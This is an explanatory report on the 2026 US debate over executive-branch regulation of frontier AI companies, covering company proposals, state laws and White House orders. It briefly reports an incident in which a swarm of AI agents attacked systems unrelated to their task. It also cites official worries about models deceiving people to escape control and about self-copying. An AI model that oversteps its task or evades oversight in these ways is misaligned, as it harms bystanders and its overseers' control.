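# Should the US Executive Branch Regulate Frontier AI Companies? The Debate, and the Companies' Own Requests for Rules

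## The companies, the agencies and the kinds of rule in dispute

A few companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the United States has no general federal law on how they train them. In 2026 the heads of several of these companies asked for binding rules, the White House responded with a voluntary agreement, and people began to argue about what the request meant.

The latest round came on November 30, 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an outline for federal legislation. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two founders of OpenAI, argued for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said in an interview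 that week that there was "no path forward without regulation". On December 2, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, interpreted these statements as a plea from the builders to be stopped and suggested that the public might believe them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator would end up serving the firms it oversees instead of the public.

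That exchange leaves two questions. The first is whether the executive branch (the president, the White House offices and the federal departments and agencies) should regulate these companies. The second is whether the companies' request is evidence of a danger that frightens the people closest to it or of an advantage the companies expect from the rules. People tend to answer both at once, but a company's motive doesn't determine whether a rule is good, since it can request a good rule for selfish reasons or a bad one sincerely.

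In July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI down if that became necessary, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). Amodei took up the same idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). "Pacing" here means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction. Neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). On September 29 the president and six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the September accord).

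### Which companies count

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Musk's company SpaceXAI are all frontier developers. A bank that puts one of their chatbots on its website is not, because it doesn't train the model, and most of the proposals in this debate would not apply to it.

The group's boundaries are less clear. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (the older name for Musk's AI company) as the companies at the White House in September. Nvidia is there mainly because it makes the chips the others train their models on. Microsoft is not on the list, although it builds its own models and its AI chief has asked for regulation as bluntly as anyone.

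This vagueness is harmless in a newspaper, but a law has to specify which developers it covers. Legislators usually set a threshold of computing power or revenue below which a developer is exempt. California's law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it reserves the heavier duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue. People disagree about where to set the threshold. Sacks worries about the cost of rules for small custom models, while safety advocates, as VandeHei and Allen point out, have long worried about small models that anyone can download and strip of their guardrails.

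### Who in government could act

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It binds a private company only where a statute gives the president or an agency that power. An order can therefore reorganise a testing office quickly but may be unable to stop a company from releasing a model.

The offices around the president advise and coordinate, but for the most part they cannot write rules for companies. Those that work on AI include the Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, the Office of the National Cyber Director, under Sean Cairncross, and the advisory council that Sacks co-chairs. In October Trump added a Super Intelligence Force, which is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence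 Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, so the name doesn't indicate which systems the group will deal with.

Most federal rules for industry come from departments and agencies acting under a statute. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, uses cars as a comparison. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. Congress gave it the power to do this, but no agency has an equivalent power over frontier models.

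The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. It tests advanced AI models by agreement with the companies, but it cannot forbid a release. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News. In April the Commerce Department hired a director and dismissed that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in since. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

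It is also unclear who runs the centre. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had reportedly invited the two men to co-manage the centre. Some critics fear that officials will tone down test results to please the industry. Others expect that a centre closer to the president will get more attention and perhaps more money. The disagreement matters because "the executive branch should regulate AI" could mean regulation by a technical agency with a legal mandate and published findings, or by a few White House officials, and someone might reasonably support the first and oppose the second.

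Congress gave independent agencies some independence from the White House by having commissioners with fixed terms run them. The best known in this debate is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban on unfair and deceptive business practices and could in principle pursue an AI company that misled its customers about safety. The FTC's statute lets the president remove commissioners only for cause. The Trump administration rejects that restriction and dismissed two commissioners in 2025, so the agency is less independent than the label suggests. This report counts the FTC as part of the executive branch.

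Congress, which is outside the executive branch, is the body that can impose a new duty on every frontier developer in the country or authorize an agency to do so. Each state can also pass its own laws, but Congress can override them with a federal law (pre-emption). Amodei's November proposal outlines a statute, so his request goes to Congress first, although executive officials would presumably enforce the law.

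### From a promise to a speed limit

"Regulation" covers measures that differ greatly in what they require. The table lists the main kinds in rough order of force. An embedded evaluator, in the third row, is an outside examiner with employee-like access to an AI company.

| Kind of measure | What it means for the company | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | It makes a promise, with no legal penalty for breaking it | The internal controls, audits and board oversight in the September accord |
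| Disclosure | It must tell the public or the government how it handles risk | California's requirement that large developers publish a safety framework |
| Mandatory testing and audit | It must let others check its models and its claims | Independent audits and embedded evaluators, if Congress made them compulsory |
| Pre-release approval | It may not release a model, or train one, until a public authority agrees | The rule for medicines, which a maker may not sell until the Food and Drug Administration approves them |
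| Limit on capability or pace | It must stop at a ceiling, or wait, before going further | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to develop the next one |

Every row below the top one is a binding rule, meaning a legal duty with a penalty for breach. Federal policy on frontier models is currently in the top row. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that its terms were voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized them as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

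The table's order is only rough, because it combines how binding a measure is with how demanding it is. Anthropic recently delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks. This was a limit on pace, which is at the bottom of the table, but no law required it. A legal duty can be as light as filing a form once a year.

Pre-release approval is stricter than a government power to block training or releases, which Amodei has suggested, though people often confuse the two. If an agency with only a power to block does nothing, the company can release its model, but under an approval rule the company has to wait until the agency agrees. The difference would be small with a large, quick regulator. With a testing centre of CAISI's present size, the choice of rule could determine the outcome in nearly every case, since a power to block would often go unused and an approval rule could leave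 finished models waiting in a queue.

Product liability does not fit in the table. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that Sacks argued in September that it should discipline AI companies. Nobody inspects the model beforehand, but the company pays afterwards if its product injures someone. This is still a legal constraint, possibly quite a severe one, but it requires no approval and no new regulator.

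### What people mean when they support regulation

Amodei and Eli Lifland both think the government should regulate frontier AI, but they disagree about how. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors with little human involvement). He calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to get ahead. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting research group, thinks the essay is a step in the right direction but falls well short of what is needed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible, to buy time and to show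 China that the United States is serious, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

The other supporters hold positions between and around these two. Altman and Brockman want companies to prove their safeguards work before crossing each new capability threshold. Hassabis has backed the principle of human control and said he looks forward to working out the balance with governments, which commits him to fairly little. The employees who signed the July letter asked for the means to slow down if needed, not for a slowdown now. Some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic go further than their employers and want to stop training new models entirely.

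The opponents do not agree among themselves either. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported from the September event that Vance prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Yet the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine. Sacks has invited Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own, without demanding concessions from the government, so he objects to the approval regime more than to caution. In March the White House (2026) sent Congress a *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that opposed any new federal rulemaking body for AI but asked for binding age-assurance requirements on AI services that minors are likely to use. An administration can want firm rules on chatbots for children and none on the training of frontier models. Describing a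 speaker as "for" or "against" regulation is therefore close to useless without knowing which row of the table they have in mind and which body would enforce that rule.

### The law in December 2026

Congress has passed no general statute on the training or release of frontier AI, the most capable models, though ordinary law, such as that on fraud and consumer protection, still applies to AI companies. At the federal level, the September accord is voluntary, and so is a framework for testing models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House said in August it had finalised the framework but did not publish it. The binding rules aimed at frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and its duties are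 due to begin on January 1, 2027. Illinois may be a third, as its legislature has reportedly passed a bill, SB 315, but passage alone does not make it law. In March, the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state laws that impose "undue burdens" and to bar states from regulating AI development altogether. Congress has not done so, and the state laws stand.

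## What the AI companies have asked for, and what they have opposed

The companies' requests for federal rules are older than the state laws on frontier AI. On May 16, 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability and to revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. He wanted those standards to include tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself onto other machines, and he wanted outside experts to audit compliance. He also asked the senators not to burden smaller companies and open-source projects. Nine days later Microsoft published a policy paper proposing licences for the most capable models and for the data centres that run them.

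Dario Amodei appeared before the same subcommittee on July 25, 2023. He warned that within two or three years AI might supply the missing steps in making a biological weapon. He asked for tighter security along the AI supply chain, federal money to develop ways of measuring AI systems, and a requirement that new models pass safety tests before release. The testers would include third parties and national security experts in government.

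Altman and Amodei both then asked for less. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House a voluntary partnership between the companies and the federal government, combined with relief from state AI laws. That May, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for the American lead. In 2024 and 2025 Anthropic mainly pushed for transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so an early law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't fully match his record, since he had asked senators for mandatory tests in 2023.

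### Anthropic's proposals, June to December 2026

Amodei wrote in the June essay that the risks had arrived and that transparency was no longer enough. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. He wanted a regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA), which can ground unsafe aircraft. A qualified third party would test each frontier model for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

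Anthropic published a legislative framework with the essay. According to a summary also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. They would cover only developers with more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development, so a small company would be exempt however capable its model was. Civil penalties would depend on a company's worldwide annual revenue and rise with repeated violations. Developers would publish regular risk reports, hire at least one independent evaluator to review them, and protect their models from theft by outsiders and by their own staff.

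Under the framework, Congress should pre-empt state law only if it passed something at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal. Even then, pre-emption should be "surgical" and leave child safety and consumer protection to the states.

The September 12 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, moved from the testing of finished models to the speed of development. Amodei gave two reasons for the change. AI was helping to build its successors much faster than before, and in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He proposed three steps:

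- Each frontier company would admit a team of embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and called on governments to require it of the others.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

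LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* separates the third step into two policies. The first is to hold Chinese developers back through export controls on chips, tighter security at American labs and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). The second is a deal with China that would ban certain dangerous uses, require tests before release and limit how fast AI systems can improve AI.

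#### The October draft bill

On October 16, *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relayed the main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The labs could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

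A company spokesperson confirmed the draft and said that it represented the proposals in the June framework. The match was only partial. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, described three provisions that weakened it:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model.
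- To stop a model, the department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the evaluator. The court would have to weigh the harm that a block would do to the developer, to users and to the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone.
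- Federal law would displace California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and state legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

Hashim concluded that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July, and that the draft would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. But he thought the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research were better than FRONTIER's.

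The court procedure has some merit, because a judge provides some of the protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions that Amodei had asked for in June. But the draft gave that protection almost entirely to the developer. The agency would have to prove an imminent catastrophe to a judge and could not write standards in the meantime, so it would have much less power than the FAA.

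Anthropic partly backed down within days. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the pre-emption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, also reported that Anthropic had promised to revise the bill, not withdraw it.

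#### The November outline

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes the details of the five principles in the November 30 essay. A company would assess the risks whenever it started training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The fifth principle, pacing, would apply to how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

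The speed limit on self-improvement could be a 60- to 90-day wait, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait in the meantime. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company calls the 14-day wait experimental and will apply it to each model that "advances the frontier".

Two changes since October matter for who regulates. The June and October versions would have let the government stop a company from releasing or deploying a model, and the November outline would also let it stop the training of a frontier model inside the company. The October draft required the Commerce Department to persuade a judge, but Amodei now asks for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. That seems to mean an agency would decide, and a company could presumably challenge the decision in court afterwards.

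He also reversed the emphasis on the states, writing that any federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also quotes his view that regulation should not weaken existing negligence law, and that a company that follows the rules should still be liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care.

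Some critics doubted that Anthropic would stand by all this, and a week later Amodei answered one of them on X. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) published a translation of the exchange in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). According to the translation, he said that Anthropic would support all five elements in state and federal legislation. He conceded that the company should not have presented the October document as what looked like a complete bill, and that its pre-emption terms were too broad. He described the fifth element as pacing based on safety blocks. If the translation is accurate, he means slowing down by holding back particular models on safety grounds, which is milder than a fixed cap on capability.

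Anthropic's formal position in December is therefore stricter than its position in June, and the October draft is the exception. A sceptic could answer that the draft was the only one of the four written as a statute, and that a company reveals more in legal text than in an essay. Another list of principles would be weaker evidence of Anthropic's position than whether the next bill it backs includes the power to block training and leaves state laws alone.

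### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI published its governance blueprint eight days before Anthropic's June framework. Both rely on outside evaluators, but OpenAI's evaluator cannot block a deployment, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The institute added that most of what OpenAI's plan needs to function does not exist yet, and that policymakers, not OpenAI, would have to build much of it.

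In September, nine days after Amodei's first pacing essay, OpenAI called for national and international standards for frontier AI. *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposes common measurements and procedures for reporting incidents, with the United States in the lead. It also names an automated AI researcher as one of the company's main goals and says that people should remain part of the self-improvement loop. OpenAI therefore intends to build the kind of system that Amodei wants a speed limit for, though a company could build such a system and still accept a limit on how it uses it.

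Altman and Greg Brockman went further on November 30 in OpenAI's memo *People must remain in control of the future*, which says that the wish to keep people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026) quotes the memo's two principles, which are that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. To measure progress, Altman and Brockman point to perplexity, a score of how well a language model predicts text.

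This request goes further than Anthropic's in one respect. Amodei would let capabilities grow without limit as long as they grow slowly enough, while Altman and Brockman want a limit that changes over time. They argue that even a well-behaved AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. A developer could pass every safety test in Anthropic's framework and still exceed such a limit.

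It is less clear what would hold a company to the limit, since neither principle names an enforcer or a penalty. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) described the limit as something for the labs to agree on among themselves. Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, called the memo a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the second principle, which would be demanding if someone outside the company judged the safeguards. It is a fairer criticism of the first, because an evolving limit restrains a developer only if someone else decides when it changes.

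### Google, Microsoft, Musk, Meta and Nvidia

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, says that Google, like Anthropic and OpenAI, has published a blueprint for federal legislation. Demis Hassabis was much less specific when he endorsed a global pact on November 30. In the remark that VandeHei and Allen quote, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft did not say which kind of regulation he meant.

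Elon Musk has a longer record on the subject than most of them. He signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and he founded xAI a few months later. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Musk's response to Amodei's September plan as favourable, but Musk has offered nothing in 2026 as detailed as the Anthropic or OpenAI documents.

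VandeHei and Allen name nobody from Meta or Nvidia among the executives who appealed for limits on November 30. Both companies were at the White House for the September accord, but Meta had earlier refused, in July 2025, to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. Nvidia's main interest in Washington is the right to sell chips abroad. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said he prefers one federal standard to separate state rules, but a single standard could require very little.

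The claim that AI companies want regulation is therefore accurate for Anthropic, which has a detailed plan, and for OpenAI, whose plan is vaguer. Google and Microsoft support regulation in principle. On this record, the claim does not describe Meta or Nvidia.

### The laws the companies fought

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, was the best test of these requests before 2026. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and submit to yearly outside audits. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply. These requirements were less demanding than the licence Altman had proposed to the Senate a year earlier.

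OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill might drive engineers and companies out of California. Meta argued that developers would stop releasing open models if the law held them responsible for what other people did with them. Musk supported the bill, though he said it was a tough call.

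Anthropic took a middle course on SB 1047. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if the legislature dropped a planned state regulator and the power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred. After the legislature made many of these changes, the company wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but stopped short of endorsing it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his December reply, Amodei defended the company's approach to SB 1047 and its successor as pragmatic. He said Anthropic had pushed for the strictest rules that could pass and had been criticized by both opponents of regulation and safety advocates.

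In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta reportedly urged the Senate to keep it. Amodei publicly opposed the ban because it would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. The Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1. In California, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a disclosure bill without most of the duties in SB 1047. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had already signed the European code or an agreement with a federal testing agency. xAI sued California at the end of the year over a different law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

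Amodei says that Anthropic helped to pass all three state laws on frontier AI. The October draft would have displaced them, which explains much of the anger it caused.

Liability has divided the companies more sharply. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded a frontier developer from liability for certain mass deaths or billion-dollar losses if it had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it. Google told the White House in 2025 that developers should not be held responsible for misuse by customers they cannot monitor. Amodei was therefore disagreeing with other developers, as well as with politicians, when he wrote in November that complying with AI rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

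Anthropic and Nvidia disagree about export controls on chips. Amodei wants stronger controls and a block on Chinese access to data centres abroad, and he has asked Congress to pass three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. Nvidia has fought chip controls under both the Biden and Trump administrations.

### The rival political committees

The industry's election money is also divided. Most of it goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate.

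Leading the Future is the largest political committee on the side of lighter rules. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, who gives as an individual and not on behalf of OpenAI. The committee says it wants a single national framework rather than a patchwork of state laws. The first candidate it chose to campaign against was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

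Meta set up its own committees. It put $20 million into one for California races and $45 million into another that supports industry-friendly candidates in other states.

On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. Brad Carson, a former congressman who co-founded Public First Action, also leads ARI, so ARI's judgments on AI legislation are not fully independent of this contest.

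At the start of the 2026 campaign, these sums came to about $190 million for the committees that want lighter or purely federal rules and $20 million from Anthropic for the side that wants stricter ones, a ratio of more than nine to one. The comparison is rough, since Leading the Future collects from many donors and Anthropic's $20 million is a single gift, but it shows that the industry as a whole has spent more on lighter or purely federal rules than on the stricter ones Anthropic supports.

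Brockman's case is the hardest to interpret. He is a leading donor to a committee that campaigned against the sponsor of a disclosure law, but he later signed a memo asking for limits on superintelligence. His positions may be consistent if he thinks only national or international limits make sense. He may also have changed his mind during 2026, as many people did.

### Whom the companies are asking

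The table sets the requests beside the opposition. "Enforcer" means the body that would make a company comply.

| Company | What it asked for | How binding | Enforcer | What it opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a 60- to 90-day wait, power to block training and release | Law, with penalties | A federal agency, once Congress creates the power | Parts of SB 1047; the 2025 ban on state AI laws; the Illinois liability shield |
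| OpenAI | Outside evaluation; shared standards; limits on superintelligence relative to people | Mixed; the November principles name no penalty | Unclear; largely agreement among the labs | SB 1047; separate state regimes |
| Google and Google DeepMind | A federal framework; a global pact on human control | Unspecified in the pact | Governments, by agreement | SB 1047; developer liability for customers' misuse |
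| Microsoft | Licences in 2023; "regulation" in 2026 | Licences would bind; the 2026 remark is general | A new agency, in the 2023 plan | State AI laws, reportedly, in 2025 |
| SpaceXAI (Musk) | A pause in 2023; support for the direction of Amodei's plan | Unspecified | Unspecified | California's law on training data |
| Meta | No comparable request | Only the voluntary accord | None | SB 1047; the European code; state AI laws, reportedly, in 2025 |
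| Nvidia | One federal standard in place of state rules | Unspecified | Federal government | Chip export controls; state-by-state rules |

The most detailed requests are addressed to Congress. Anthropic's June framework and October draft, like the November outline, call for a statute. Amodei has not asked the president to impose testing or a waiting period by executive order. In June he welcomed an order by Trump as an incremental step and said Anthropic's proposal went further.

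But the executive branch would carry out most of what he wants. The October draft gave the work to the Commerce Department, and the FAA, which he used as a model in June, is an executive agency. Anthropic is asking for executive regulation authorized by Congress.

The administration can act on a few of the requests without a new statute. It can tighten chip export controls under existing law and negotiate with China, and Amodei has praised the White House for agreeing to set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. It may also be able to reassure companies that fear an agreement to slow down together would expose them to antitrust suits.

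Amodei published his outline five weeks before Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the new majority would try to regulate AI and that the Trump administration would veto whatever passed. Even a request to Congress therefore depends on the president, unless two-thirds of each house votes to override his veto.

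## What US officials have said, from 2023 to December 2026

Because a presidential veto is likely, officials' reasons for refusing the companies' requests matter as much as the companies' reasons for asking. Some officials think the country needs no new rules, some want different rules from those the companies propose, and some want rules that the companies have no part in writing. Trump and Vance have each taken more than one of these positions, and Trump did so within two days.

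### Biden's reporting duties

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised at the White House to have outsiders test their models before release and to share what they learned about the risks. On October 30, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 and said that AI had to be governed to gain its benefits and avoid its dangers.

Under the order, a company that trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, describe how it protected the model from theft, and hand over its safety test results. The administration required this because it believed such a model might help an amateur make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or escape human control by deception. Anthropic's June 2026 framework covers much the same dangers. Biden's officials demanded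 the reports under a Korean War statute on defence production and did not claim the power to stop a model's release.

In a London speech two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris argued that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies would put profit ahead of their customers and the public. The administration also called on Congress to legislate, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in September 2026. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it never finished the rule.

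Members of Congress were friendlier to the companies then. When Altman asked for a licensing agency in May 2023, Senator Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, said he could not recall large corporations pleading for regulation before. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules himself, and Altman replied that he loved his current job.

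In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, invited Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives to a closed forum on AI. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, called it a giant cocktail party for big tech. Schumer's bipartisan working group published its recommendations in 2024, but there was little follow-up, according to the Associated Press.

### The reversals of 2025

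In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed an order that made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy and required agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order. The White House described the old policy as onerous and unnecessary government control.

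On February 11, Vance told delegates at an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He did not dismiss every safety concern, but he thought such concerns should not be the focus. He also advised governments to be wary when a massive incumbent asks for safety rules, and to ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. He said this nineteen months before Amodei published his essay on pacing, so Vance's later remarks are not simply a reaction to that essay.

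#### The AI Action Plan

The fullest statement of the administration's reasons is the AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025. The White House wrote there that private companies must be free of red tape if America is to stay ahead, and that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The text, which a database of AI laws and policies reproduces as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), also contains these instructions:

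- Agencies should find and repeal federal rules that needlessly hinder AI.
- Agencies with money to spend on AI should consider a state's AI rules and limit funding where those rules might make the money less effective.
- Officials should review FTC investigations begun under Biden, to make sure they did not rest on theories of liability that unduly burden innovation.

On its web page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the White House explains the hurry by describing a race for global dominance in which whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and security benefits.

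The plan leaves more room for oversight than its opening pages suggest. The White House acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It asked for research on how models work inside, more government capacity to test them, and some exploration of how regulators might use such tests when they apply existing law. It also said states should remain free to pass "prudent laws". The White House called AI too important to smother in bureaucracy "at this early stage", so an official could accept the plan in 2025 and still favour federal rules a year or two later.

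#### The December order against state laws

The administration was less patient with the states. The Senate had refused in July 2025 to ban state AI laws, and by the end of the year Trump was looking for another way to block them. On December 8 he wrote that there must be one rulebook, and that a company could not be expected to get 50 approvals every time it wanted to do something. He signed an order three days later. The White House lists it as "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for AI", and the order's web address contains the words "eliminating state law obstruction".

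Trump told the attorney general to form a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to identify the most burdensome of these laws, and states that kept them risked losing some federal broadband money. Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. Sacks and Kratsios were to draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state AI laws more broadly, except those on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the states' own use of AI.

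He argued that fifty sets of rules would be hard to follow, especially for start-ups, and that some states were trying to regulate conduct beyond their borders. He also objected that some laws might push developers to build ideological bias into their models, and cited Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as an example.

The complaint about 50 rulebooks is an argument for one federal rule rather than none. The order did not supply that rule, and an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, as some Republicans, including Florida governor Ron DeSantis, pointed out at the time. The order did produce the framework that the White House sent to Congress in March 2026.

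### Why the White House asked for early access in June 2026

On June 2, less than three months after that framework, Trump issued an order inviting developers to share their new models with the government for up to 30 days before a wider release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, called this a fundamental shift from the earlier hands-off approach.

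One cause was Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's flaw-finding model, which the company judged too dangerous to release to the public. According to Cameron, the model helped prompt an earlier draft order on AI safety, which Trump backed away from shortly before he signed the June version.

Mythos probably changed the minds of people who were unmoved by arguments about extinction. In 2025 the administration treated oversight as something that would slow the US in its race with China. But a model that can break into the networks of hospitals and power companies threatens the country that builds it. Early access gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have a comparable tool, so even an official who cares only about national strength can want it. The order's aims, as Cameron describes them, are mostly about cybersecurity, which supports this interpretation.

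Officials' outlook changed more than the law did. Cameron describes Biden's policy as voluntary too, which is true of its testing agreements, but its reporting requirements were mandatory. Even after June, the Trump administration required less of frontier developers than Biden had.

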